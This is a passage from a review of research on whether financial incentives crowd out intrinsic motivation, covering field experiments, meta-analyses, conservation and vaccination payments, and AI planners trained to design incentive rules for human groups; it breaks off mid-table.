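The Haifa experiments are good evidence for the narrow claim that a small, flat fine can increase the behaviour it penalises, and that cancelling the fine doesn't necessarily reverse the increase within a month. Random assignment and the second experiment support this, although no independent team seems to have repeated the experiment in real day-care centres.

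The experiments are much weaker evidence that fines destroy a sense of duty. Nobody measured how parents felt about the teachers, and parents who cared only about themselves could have behaved the same way. We also can't conclude much about large fines from the results, as Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge. They mention that many American centres charge high fees that grow with the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

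The failure in Haifa was also easy to see because lateness, which the owners wanted to reduce, went up. A much larger fine might have kept lateness low and hidden the same change in parents.

### Payment for accepting a nuclear waste site

A 1993 Swiss survey leaves the same uncertainty about what changed in people's minds. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked about 300 residents of central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, and about 51 percent said yes. When the researchers added that each resident would receive about $2,000 to $6,500 a year in compensation, the share fell to 25 percent. They then improved the offer, and only one person who had refused changed their mind.

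Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had weakened people's sense of civic duty. However, they had asked the same people both questions, one after the other. Some may have said no the second time because the offer felt like a bribe from the interviewer, or because a question about money made them reconsider the risks. The answers were also not binding.

Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, avoided the first of these problems. They asked more than 6,500 German households how they would vote in an imaginary referendum on new overhead power lines in their neighbourhood. A randomly chosen third heard nothing about compensation. Another third learned that their community would receive 100, 250 or 500 euros a year per household, which by law it would have to spend on nature conservation. The rest learned that each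 household would receive one of these yearly amounts directly.

Payments to households significantly reduced support, as the researchers expected and as the Swiss survey would suggest. Payments to the community, which the researchers expected to increase support, had no significant effect.

Why would an offer of money be such a weak reason to vote yes? Simora and colleagues adapt a model from the Swiss study that offers one answer. In it, a larger payment increases a person's support only if

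*p*ₛ + *m*ₛᵣ > 0

Here *p*ₛ is how much a little more support from that person increases the chance that the project goes ahead and the payment is made. *m*ₛᵣ is how much a larger payment changes the person's intrinsic reward for giving more support, and it is negative if the payment crowds out the motive. In a large referendum one vote hardly affects the result, so *p*ₛ is close to zero and even a slight loss of motive could outweigh the money. A payment that depends only on a person's own act, such as a fee for giving blood, doesn't have this weakness.

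But the German result doesn't prove that people's sense of civic duty weakened. They may have taken the offer as a sign that power lines were more harmful than they had thought, and voted no out of concern for their health or the value of their home. Simora and colleagues accept that either explanation could be right. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee had also considered this possibility, but few of their respondents said that a larger payment implied a larger risk. That is some evidence against it in the Swiss case, although people may not recognise everything that influences their answers.

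Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same credible information about the risks, then asking them to estimate those risks before and after an offer of money. If support fell but the estimates stayed the same, a change in motive would be the more likely cause.

The effect may also depend on the country. Simora and colleagues cite a survey covering most of the European Union in which compensating the community slightly increased acceptance in most countries but reduced it in Germany.

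### Paid charity collectors

Gneezy and Rustichini measured real effort rather than survey answers in a study of 180 Israeli secondary-school students collecting for charity door to door in pairs. All of the students heard how important the cause was. The researchers promised some pairs 1 percent of what they collected and others 10 percent, and paid this from their own funds so that the charity lost nothing.

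Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs paid 1 percent of what they collected brought in 154, and pairs paid 10 percent brought in 219. The smaller payment came to only about 1.5 shekels per pair, so it gave them almost no financial reason to work harder. With the larger payment, about 22 shekels per pair, collections recovered most of the difference but did not exceed those of the unpaid pairs.

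As in the IQ test, a very small payment was worse than none. This fits the idea that a price changes how people see a task, but the students could also have concluded that the organisers put little value on their work. The experiment can't show whether their motive recovered, because the researchers didn't send the same students out again without pay.

A later field experiment did not find this pattern. The economists Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and Kelsey Jack recruited more than a thousand hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka, Zambia, to sell condoms for a public health programme. Some worked as volunteers, some kept a small share of the price and some kept most of it. Neither paid group sold significantly more or less than the volunteers. Unlike the earlier participants, these were adults who already sold things for a living, so a small commission may not have seemed strange to them. Still,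 the result shows that a small payment for charitable work does not always backfire.

### Blood donors again

Research on blood donation has found a similar pattern. Deschamps and Pénin cite 1973 work with students in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood offered and larger payments increased it again. Mellström and Johannesson's Gothenburg experiment tested only one payment, so it can't show whether a larger one would have reversed the fall.

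The 10-point fall in students' willingness to take the health examination is also uncertain. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had some 87 students, and the margin of error on the fall is about 14 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4. The researchers would have needed about 370 students in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall of 10 points.

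The outcome was also only a first step towards donating blood. A student who turned down the examination may have disliked being paid for it but still been willing to give blood later. The students had never donated before, whereas the Swiss study that found a benefit from lottery tickets followed people who had. A small payment could plausibly put off someone deciding whether to become a donor but not someone who already gives blood out of habit. Testing that would require making the same offer to both groups and counting the donations that followed.

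## How common crowding out is and whether it outlasts the incentive

A single case such as the Haifa fine can show that an incentive sometimes backfires, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers use meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. On average, rewards in psychologists' experiments reduce people's later interest in enjoyable tasks, while financial incentives in economists' experiments have almost no effect on performance.

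### Pooled studies of motivation

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies. Its main outcome was free-choice behaviour, or what people do once the reward has ended and nobody requires them to continue, as in Deci's puzzle experiment.

| Reward given for | Effect on free-choice behaviour | Effect on self-reported interest |
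|---|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Completing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 | Not significant |
| Praise, with no other reward | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Each number is the average difference between rewarded and unrewarded people, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose unrewarded students spend an average of 4 minutes on puzzles in a free period, with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes. An effect of −0.40 means rewarded students spend 1 minute less on average. The two groups still overlap a lot. If you picked one student at random from each group, the rewarded student would spend longer on the puzzles about 39 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the reward made no difference.

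Rewards affected people's behavior more than their reported interest. Some people may have stopped because they felt they had done what the reward was for, not because they enjoyed the task less. Tangible rewards also tended to harm children's motivation more than college students'.

These averages are probably too large. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do monetary incentives undermine performance on intrinsically enjoyable tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 tests of this kind and found that a typical group had 15 people. With two groups of 15, a true effect of −0.40 would be statistically significant less than one time in five. The observed effect would have to reach about −0.75 to be significant, so a study this small that detects the effect also exaggerates it. If researchers publish significant results more often than nonsignificant ones, the average of the published studies is exaggerated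 too. None of the psychology meta-analyses corrected for this.

Whether a study finds crowding out also depends on which outcome it measures. If someone solves six puzzles in 6 minutes instead of 8, the change would count as lost motivation in a study that recorded only time, but as an improvement in one that recorded puzzles per minute. None of the tests that Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed reported time, output and productivity together.

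Cerasoli and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, studied performance at school, at work and in physical activities across 183 samples with 212,468 people. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, so motivation accounted for roughly 4 to 20 percent of the variation in performance. Motivation predicted quality better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted quantity. A planner who measures only how much people produce could therefore miss most of the damage from lost motivation.

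Intrinsic motivation also mattered less to performance when the incentive depended directly on performance. Cerasoli and colleagues liken this to crowding out, but the finding doesn't show that anyone's motivation fell. A strong incentive could make interested and uninterested people perform more alike without changing how interested they are.

### Pooled studies of performance

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, pooled 1,568 estimates from 44 economics papers, with about three quarters of the estimates coming from field experiments. The outcomes included school grades, charitable acts, games and work. To compare them, the researchers converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which measures how closely performance follows the incentive once other variables in the analysis are held constant:

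*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how noisy the estimate is, and *df* is the degrees of freedom, which in a large study is close to the number of observations. An estimate that is just statistically significant, with *t* = 2 and *df* = 1,000, gives a correlation of 0.06.

The average correlation was 0.046, which was already tiny. Cala and colleagues then corrected it for publication bias. A noisy study needs a large estimate to reach significance, so if researchers mostly publish significant results, the noisiest studies will report the largest effects. The simplest correction fits a line:

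estimated effect = *a* + *b* × standard error

The slope *b* measures the bias, and *a* is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. Most versions of the correction give an *a* of about 0.02. In an experiment with two equal groups, that equals about 0.04 on the scale Deci and colleagues used. One method also implied that significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

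After correction, the average correlation in laboratory experiments was 0.07, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.14. In field experiments, the effect was close to zero regardless of the task, the size of the reward or the kind of participant. Some incentives do work despite the small average effect, including the vaccination payments described below.

A net effect near zero could mean that the price effect and crowding out cancel each other, or that both are small. If crowding out were the main reason for the near-zero effect, incentives should do worst on appealing tasks, where people have more interest to lose. But before correction, the average correlation was higher for appealing tasks (0.069) than for unappealing ones (0.025). Cala and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that thinking about a reward distracts people from the task and that many studies measure performance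 poorly.

Psychologists and economists disagree less than these averages suggest, because psychologists mostly measure interest after the reward ends and economists mostly measure output while it is available. A reward could easily raise output while it lasts and reduce interest afterward, and each group would then report only one of the two effects. Publication bias may widen the gap between their results, since economists usually expect incentives to work and many psychologists expect them to backfire.

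IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review from about 2016, proposes another explanation. According to the review, studies finding harm mostly relied on what people said they would do, or on people who knew they were being studied. Studies finding benefits mostly recorded the real behaviour of people who didn't know. In the few that continued after the incentive ended, behaviour did not fall below its earlier level. Teachers at informal schools in rural India, for example, were absent less often during and after a programme that monitored attendance and paid for it. But the parents in Haifa also didn't know they were being studied, and their lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

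### Pay for an enjoyable task

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also ran their own test, using a task that people were happy to do for nothing. They recruited volunteers to taste and rate cookies over two sessions, with more cookies as the only reward. The volunteers thought they were helping with market research. Some learned at the start of the first session that they would earn 75 cents per cookie rated, and at the start of the second that the pay had ended. A control group never received pay.

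Esteves-Sorenson described the results in an interview with Madrian, in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. In the first session, paid tasters rated 62 percent more cookies than the control group and worked 29 percent faster. After the pay ended, they still rated slightly more cookies and worked faster than the control group. They spent a little less time on the task, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the puzzle example, a researcher who recorded only time would have seen a hint of crowding out, even though the tasters' output had not fallen below the control group's.

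The tasters seemed to rate less carefully after the pay ended, although the evidence is only suggestive. The researchers think the tasters may have been annoyed at losing money they had come to expect. A third group knew from the start that only the first session would be paid, and its performance did not suffer. If annoyance was the cause, the damage came from ending the pay unexpectedly rather than from the pay itself.

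### Employers and workers after incentives end

*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) found a loss of cooperation that did outlast the incentive. Its eight experiments involved 500 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. In each round, a student acting as an employer offered another student, the worker, a wage and requested a level of effort from 1 to 20. A worker who accepted received the wage and could then choose any level of effort. Each unit of effort earned the employer 35 points, and each unit after the first cost the worker 7. A selfish worker would therefore always choose 1, even though an effort of 20 would earn the pair the most points in total.

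In some phases of the game, employers could add an incentive of up to 80 points, either a fine for workers who fell short of the requested effort or a bonus for those who reached it. An effort of 12 cost the worker 77 points and an effort of 13 cost 84, so the largest incentive could make 12 worthwhile for a selfish worker, but any higher effort depended on goodwill.

Each phase lasted ten rounds. The researchers compared effort in the phase after incentives with effort at the same stage among students who never had them.

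| Experience before the final phase | Effort after incentives | Effort without any incentives |
|---|---|---|
| New partner each round, incentives from the start | 1.84 | 4.24 |
| New partner each round, one phase without incentives first | 2.98 | 4.15 |
| Same partner throughout, one phase without incentives first | 12.55 | 16.91 |

The differences in the top and bottom rows are statistically significant, but the one in the middle row is not.

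While the incentives were available, they seemed to raise effort among students who changed partners. Average effort was 6.29 when incentives came first and 7.73 when they came after a phase without them, compared with about 4.3 for students who never had incentives. But when the fine or bonus was large enough to make the requested effort worthwhile, about three quarters of workers chose exactly that effort and almost nobody gave more.

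Pairs who stayed together put in about as much effort after the incentives ended as before they began, so comparing before and after would have found no loss. But effort kept rising in a control group of pairs that never had incentives. The incentives seem to have prevented similar growth in cooperation in the pairs that received them.

Most of the loss came from employers, who offered lower wages after the phase with incentives and got less effort in return. More workers gave only the minimum effort, but those who gave more than that still responded to a higher wage about as strongly as before. At a wage of 200 points, the researchers' model predicts an effort of 3.49 for students who had incentives from the start and 4.63 for students who never had them.

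This loss differs from the one in Deci's experiments because the students remained largely willing to return a favour but received fewer of them. Gächter and colleagues conclude that employers who pay well enough can still get high effort. But the experiments lasted only two hours, so they can't show whether employers would have become more generous again in time.

### Generous donors in Senegal

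Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, designed a test that separates a change in motive from a change in price. They gave 2,058 people in rural Senegal real money to keep or donate to a public good. Everyone played two games in random order. In one, donors received a private reward for donations up to a threshold, but not beyond it.

People who donated more than the threshold without the reward gave 13 percent less with it, on average. Under separability, their donations should not have fallen, because each additional coin cost them the same in both games and the reward left them slightly richer. The fall was larger among the most generous donors and among people who were wealthier or better educated.

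Chance could explain some of this, because people selected for an unusually large donation in one game will tend to give less in another. Lancker and colleagues reply that chance would have the same effect whichever game came first, but donations fell much more when the game with the reward came second.

When people played with the reward first, their donations did not change much after it was removed. The researchers take this to mean that the effect mostly disappears once the reward ends, but a reward that reduced donations in both games would produce the same pattern. A better test would compare unrewarded donations from people who had already played with the reward and people who had not.

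### Payments for conservation

Many governments and charities pay landowners to protect forests or water, often for only a few years. If the payments weakened landowners' own reasons for conservation, the land could end up worse off than if nobody had paid them. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments in which 2,894 people who use natural resources in real life made 44,540 conservation decisions. They found that payments increased conservation while they lasted and, on average, caused no crowding out after the payments ended.

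The payments worked better when conservation benefited local people than when it benefited outsiders, but there was no sign that the effect after payments ended differed between the two cases. According to Monash University's summary, *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?*, the meta-analysis covered 16 experiments, and payments had the most effect on people who had conserved least at the start.

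This result seems to conflict with the Swiss experiments, but differences between the two situations could explain why. The Swiss employers chose the incentives, benefited from the effort and could cut the next wage if a worker disappointed them. Landowners paid by an outside programme have less reason to feel distrusted by someone they deal with, and they may have no employer who could become less generous. No experiment has varied these features to see which of them matters.

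The results may also depend partly on the comparison used. According to Monash University, most participants conserved about as much after the payments as before them. The Swiss pairs who stayed together would also have shown little change in a before-and-after comparison, despite their loss relative to the control group.

Vorlaufer and colleagues warn that weaknesses in the experiments limit how far the result applies. The most obvious is that many such experiments measure behaviour only minutes after the payment ends. *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues, 2023) reports a much longer test in western Uganda. A two-year programme there had paid landowners in randomly chosen villages to protect forests and plant native trees. Six years after the last payment, the researchers offered 753 landowners a choice of free tree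 seedlings: eucalyptus, which grows faster and earns money sooner, or native trees, which are better for soil and groundwater.

In villages where landowners could have joined the programme, native trees made up 60.6 percent of the seedlings they chose, compared with 57.5 percent in the other villages, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores for intrinsic motivation were almost identical, at 0.787 and 0.783 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landowners in the programme villages were 9 percentage points less likely to report planting any trees in the past year, but there was no such gap for native trees.

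The Uganda result is the best evidence that a motive can survive a payment for years, but it doesn't rule out a small loss of motivation. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the choice of seedlings is at least 6 points, so the true effect could be a fall of about 3 points. The researchers also had no measure of motivation from before the programme. And the programme gave landowners frequent contact with its staff, which may have taught them more about the benefits of forests and offset some harm from the payments.

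Another study, listed by Steimanis, looked at people who lost their payments from a real conservation programme in Colombia while the programme continued. It also found no crowding out of motivation or donations, even though losing a payment that others keep seems especially likely to cause resentment.

### Payments for vaccination

The largest test of the side effects of payment comes from Sweden. In 2021, researchers offered 1,131 people 200 kronor (about $24) to have a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine within 30 days, and offered 3,888 others nothing. The payment raised the vaccination rate by 4 percentage points. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* reports the follow-up, which used official records for all participants and surveys of more than half.

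Nobody paid for the second or third dose, so the researchers could test whether the offer did harm once payment ended. People who had been offered money for the first dose were no less likely to get either later dose, and no slower to do so. They also felt as much moral obligation to get vaccinated, gave as much to vaccination charities, trusted vaccine providers as much and were as likely to donate blood. Across 21 outcomes, the researchers could rule out any harm as large as 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect. For moral obligation, they could rule out a fall of more than about 0.08 standard deviations, which is far smaller than the losses Deci and colleagues reported.

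Second-dose uptake is an imperfect test of whether the payment reduced motivation. The payment had persuaded more people to have a first dose, so more were due for a second, which could have hidden a slight loss of motivation among the rest. The researchers also compared only people who had taken the first dose, but the payment had changed who was in that group. The survey measures avoid this problem because they covered both vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

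The same researchers tested American state programmes that had paid people to get vaccinated. They told some of 3,062 people about the payments their state had offered, which most hadn't known about. About five days later, this information had not reduced their trust in the state government, their sense of duty or their willingness to have another dose.

A newer experiment seems to show the opposite. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), from UCLA's health policy centre, reports on 513 American adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccination. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated without a payment but declined when asked to consider one. Considering a payment also reduced belief that the vaccine was safe by 9 percentage points and public-spirited attitudes to vaccination by 10. These effects were concentrated among men, racial and ethnic minorities, and people who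 already trusted the vaccine less.

The Swedish researchers made a real offer to a broad group and followed behaviour for months, whereas the UCLA researchers asked hesitant people to think about a payment and recorded their immediate response. The UCLA experiment can't show whether those people's doubts would have lasted or kept them from getting vaccinated. The figure of one in seven also leaves out anyone who moved from no to yes, so it isn't the net effect of a payment.

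The Swedish study did not include a very hesitant group, so its result doesn't show that the UCLA finding is wrong. The American state study didn't find harm among more hesitant people either, but there the researchers told people about a past programme instead of asking them to consider a payment for themselves.

The effect of a payment could also depend on when it is offered. David Comerford of the University of Stirling points out in *It Remains an Open Question Whether Financial Incentives for Vaccination Diminish Trust* that Swedes had months to form an opinion of the vaccine before anyone offered them money. About 73 percent of people in the trial got vaccinated without a payment. If a government offered money for taking a newly approved vaccine, people might reasonably suspect that it was risky. Neither the Swedish study nor the study of American states tested this.

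Results from other countries also depend on the setting. Seitz, Shimizutani and Yamada found that offering payment had no meaningful effect on people's intention to get vaccinated in Tajikistan, but reduced it by up to 22 percent in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan. Most respondents disapproved of such payments, especially where the offers reduced intentions most. As in the UCLA experiment, these were stated intentions.

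The results are more encouraging in studies that recorded actual vaccinations. In *Incentives to Vaccinate*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2024) found that a guaranteed $20 raised uptake by 13 percentage points at first and by 9 in the long run, with no harm to later vaccination. The gain probably shrank because some unpaid people got vaccinated later. The same team ran the Swedish study, so an independent test among people with little trust in a vaccine would be more informative than another trial like these.

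### When a loss is most likely to last

A lasting loss seems most likely when cooperation depends on how people treat each other. In the Swiss experiments, incentives made employers less generous, which gave workers less reason to make an effort. Lateness in Haifa may have sustained itself in a similar way. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the Swiss evidence comes from one group of students over two hours.

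People who already do a lot without payment also have more motivation to lose. The most generous donors in Senegal reduced their donations most, while conservation payments increased conservation most among people who had conserved least. The evidence for this pattern is fairly good while an incentive is in force, but weak after it ends.

It is less clear whether cooperating voluntarily first protects people from crowding out. In Switzerland, the loss after incentives ended was smaller among students who had first played without them. In Senegal, the reward did more damage when people had first donated without it. Both findings could be right, because the Swiss one concerns behaviour after the incentive and the Senegalese one concerns behaviour during it. Neither is enough for a planner to decide when to introduce an incentive.

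Payments are least likely to cause a lasting loss of motivation when they are modest, temporary, and for something people have other good reasons to do. The evidence for this is firm for COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden, where the study was large enough to detect even small harms. It is moderately firm for conservation, where many short experiments and one long one agree. Neither result is grounds for confidence when people distrust the planner.

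Most of these studies tested an incentive that stayed the same until it was removed. In the Swiss experiments, however, employers could change the fine or bonus in every round. No group had a fixed incentive for comparison, so the experiments can't show whether those changes contributed to the loss.

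## AI systems that learn how to reward cooperation or win votes

AI researchers have built planners that learn which incentives to offer, and have tested several of them on people playing for money. In sessions of about half an hour, the planners raised cooperation or won votes. None of the experiments with people was designed to measure what happened after the planner was removed. In a study with artificial players, researchers switched the planner off, and cooperation fully persisted in only one of three games.

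### How researchers train a planner

A system that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than people can give it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used about 10 million simulated games to train one planner. The simulated players were neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that an algorithm tunes towards a goal. The team, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, named the method Democratic AI. It has five steps:

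1. Collect human play. The team gathered roughly 4,000 records of people playing an investment game under various rules.
2. Train networks to imitate it. Each network received every player's coins, contributions and payouts, and learned to predict what one player would contribute next. A separate formula predicted how that player would vote.
3. Train the planner against the imitations. The planner divided up the money, the imitations responded, and an algorithm adjusted the planner towards whatever won more of their votes.
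4. Freeze the planner and test it on new people, alongside rival rules.
5. Add the new records to the old ones and repeat.

Because of the fourth step, the planner stops learning before any participant encounters it, so each one faces a fixed rule. The experiments therefore test how people respond to an incentive that a system has already learned, not to a system that keeps learning from them.

The imitations also have a weakness, because they are based on people who played under other, often worse, rules. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the people who built these systems, calls this a paradox. Researchers need good imitations to train a good planner, but they need people to play under that planner before they can make good imitations. Repeating both steps helps, though imitations of short games may still miss slow changes in motives.

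### A rule that won votes

In the Democratic AI game, four players received coins each round and chose how many to pay into a fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a referee divided it among them. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Players spent ten rounds under each of two referees and then voted. The more votes a referee won, the more likely it was to run the last four rounds, which also earned players money.

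The AI's rule competed with three rules that correspond to positions in political philosophy. Suppose the players receive 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. Everyone pays in everything except one of the poorer players, who pays in 1. The fund grows from 19 coins to 30.4, and the three rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Player who gave 10 of 10 | Each player who gave 4 of 4 | Player who gave 1 of 4 |
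|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal amounts | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Libertarian | Coins given | 16 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins given | 9.4 | 9.4 | 2.3 |

The rule learned in training was close to the liberal egalitarian one but harsher on players who gave little. It rewarded players for the share of their coins they gave and returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half, as the player who gave 1 coin of 4 would have done.

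The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule. All three margins are statistically significant. In the most unequal groups, however, the AI's rule won 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from half.

Koster and colleagues also compared the AI's rule with human referees. They trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players who tried both, 63.3 percent preferred the AI's rule. The human referees had given poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of what they had.

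Training the planner on imitations seems to have mattered. The team trained a second planner against simulated players who only maximised their own money. When players had unequal coins, this planner paid out mainly to the three poorer ones, who held most of the votes. Real players with 10 coins soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Of the participants, 57.2 percent preferred the planner trained on imitations. When all four players had the same number of coins, the two planners did about equally well.

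Votes and high contributions are both weak evidence about players' motives. The formula that stood in for voters during training depended only on how much each rule paid a player relative to the coins they received, so a rule could score well even if it made players care less about each other. Under the libertarian rule, a player gets back 1.6 coins for each coin they contribute, so even a completely selfish player would contribute everything.

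The liberal egalitarian rule, by contrast, relies on richer players being willing to contribute at a loss. If all four players in the example pay in everything, each gets 8.8 coins back. That more than doubles a poorer player's 4 coins, but leaves the richer player with less than the 10 they could have kept. In an earlier experiment with this rule, poorer players learned to give more over ten rounds while richer players' contributions stayed flat.

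The AI's rule is similar, so it may have depended on the richer player's goodwill, or on that player not having done the arithmetic. The richer player in this example holds 10 of the group's 22 coins. Ten rounds give goodwill little time to fade, but if it faded in a longer game, the fund would shrink for everyone.

In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a follow-up system without using rival rules. They began with a random rule and asked people to play two games under identical copies of it. The games turned out differently only because people play unpredictably, and the players' votes showed which outcome they preferred. The team trained models to imitate the players, improved the rule and recruited new players, repeating this process seven times with 1,656 people in all. The final rule won 54.3 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a lead that fell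 just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Contributions were about the same under both rules.

Balaguer and colleagues also found that their imitations from the early stages predicted later participants progressively worse. This suggests that different rules produce different behaviour, but because each stage used new people, it is not evidence that anyone's motives changed with experience.

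### A planner that kept a shared resource going

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner to maximise the total money that players took home, rather than votes. The game starts with a pool of 200 units. In each round the planner offers some of the pool to each of four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent, up to the pool's limit of 200. If the pool runs out, nobody earns any more. A group can go on indefinitely if everyone keeps 29 percent of each offer, but any one player earns more by keeping extra.

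In the first experiment, 160 groups played a 40-round game without knowing its length in advance. Forty groups had the AI planner, and the other 120 had one of three fixed rules. The equal rule offered every player the same amount, and only 5 percent of its games lasted to the end. The proportional rule based each player's offer on what that player had returned in the previous round. Sixty percent of its games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still receiving offers, because anyone who once returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under a half-and-half mixture of these two rules, 30 percent of games lasted to the end.

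The AI planner kept 65 percent of games going, more than half of them with all four players. Its groups earned about 150 percent more than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4 under the proportional rule, on a scale where 0 means everyone gets the same and 1 means one person gets everything.

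The planner typically cut off a player who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. The researchers turned this second habit into a simple formula that they could explain to players:

offer = *R* × [*w*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *s*], with *w* = (*R*/200)²²

Here *R* is the size of the pool and *s* is the player's share of everything the group returned in the previous round. The weight *w* determines how equal the offers are. When the pool is full, *w* is 1 and everyone gets the same offer. At 190 units *w* is about a third, and at 160 it is less than 0.01. A player who had just returned nothing would therefore get about 15 units from a pool of 190, but less than 1 unit from a pool of 160.

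In a second experiment, groups earned about as much under this formula as under the AI planner, and the earnings were distributed more equally. After the team retrained the planner on more data, groups earned more under it than under the formula, but the earnings were again distributed less equally.

Players clearly preferred the formula, rating it fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. But the instructions explained how the formula worked, while players with the AI planner learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The preference could therefore come from the explanation as much as from the formula itself.

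A final experiment gave people longer exposure, with groups playing three games in a row, about 80 rounds in total. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule. This is some evidence against rapid erosion of people's motives to cooperate while the planner is in use. But players also had more time to learn which choices earned more, which could raise earnings even if they cared less about each other.

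Much longer games have only been simulated. With simulated players imitating people, games lasted an average of 271 rounds under the first AI planner and 105 under the proportional rule. These results assume that people would respond in round 200 as they do in the first 40 rounds, which would be wrong if crowding out happened gradually.

### A planner that recommended connections

An AI planner can also raise cooperation without paying people to cooperate. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) connected 16 people in a network to play a 15-round game. In each round, a player could cooperate, which cost 0.05 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.1 units, or defect, which cost nothing. The planner then recommended connections to make or break, and players could refuse. The researchers had trained it on simulated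 players to maximise a combination of players' earnings and the quality of its recommendations.

Groups started with about 70 percent of players cooperating. By the last round, cooperation had fallen to 42.8 percent in networks that never changed and to 61.2 percent under an existing method that separates cooperators from defectors. It rose to 77.7 percent under the AI planner.

The planner connected cooperators to each other and broke connections between defectors. It left most defectors with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated. A simple rule that copied this pattern worked just as well. A planner that only connected people as densely as possible made cooperation fall sharply, so having more neighbours doesn't explain the result.

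Defectors under the AI planner earned more on average than cooperators, so immediate gain can't fully explain why people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity played a part, and the pattern also fits conditional cooperation. The planner seems to have relied on social motives rather than replacing them. Cooperation kept rising over the 15 rounds, so there is no sign that the planner eroded those motives in that time.

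### Planners for artificial players

Simulations can run for much longer than experiments with people, but the simulated players may have no motives for incentives to erode. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to set income taxes in a simulated economy where workers gather materials, trade and build houses. The workers also learn, and some began shifting income between years to pay less tax. In one version of the economy, the planner balanced equality and productivity 12 percent better than a leading formula from tax theory.

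Each worker tries to maximise

*u* = (*C*^(1−*η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*) − *L*

where *C* is the worker's money, *L* is the total labour done and *η* determines how quickly extra money loses its value. A tax can change *C*, and it can change how much labour the worker chooses to do. It can't change how the worker feels about working. The formula therefore builds in separability, the assumption that an incentive leaves motives alone, and no result from this economy could reveal crowding out.

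*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026), a newer study, has the same problem. Its planner divides many small, overlapping pools among simulated players, and cooperation reaches almost 100 percent, compared with almost none under equal division. But the players change strategy by a fixed rule based on their payoffs, so they cannot resent the planner or come to see cooperation differently.

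Artificial players can still show whether cooperation lasts when only the incentives change. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) tested this with pairs of simple learners that repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Both learners gradually shifted towards whichever choice earned more points. A planner could reward or penalise either one by up to 3 points per round.

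The planner's algorithm works by predicting how the learners will adjust. It sets rewards to maximise

*V*(*θ*₁ + Δ*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂)

where *θ* is a number that determines how likely a learner is to cooperate, Δ*θ* is the change that the rewards will cause at the next step, and *V* is the pair's combined payoff, not counting the rewards. Baumann's version also subtracts a small charge for the rewards it hands out, so that the planner spends no more than it needs to.

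The team ran the planner for 4,000 rounds, then switched it off and let the learners play 4,000 more. They used three classic games, which differ in how much a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting. In the table, *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates, and each percentage is the probability that both players cooperate.

| Game | Gain from cooperating | No planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
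|---|---|---|---|---|
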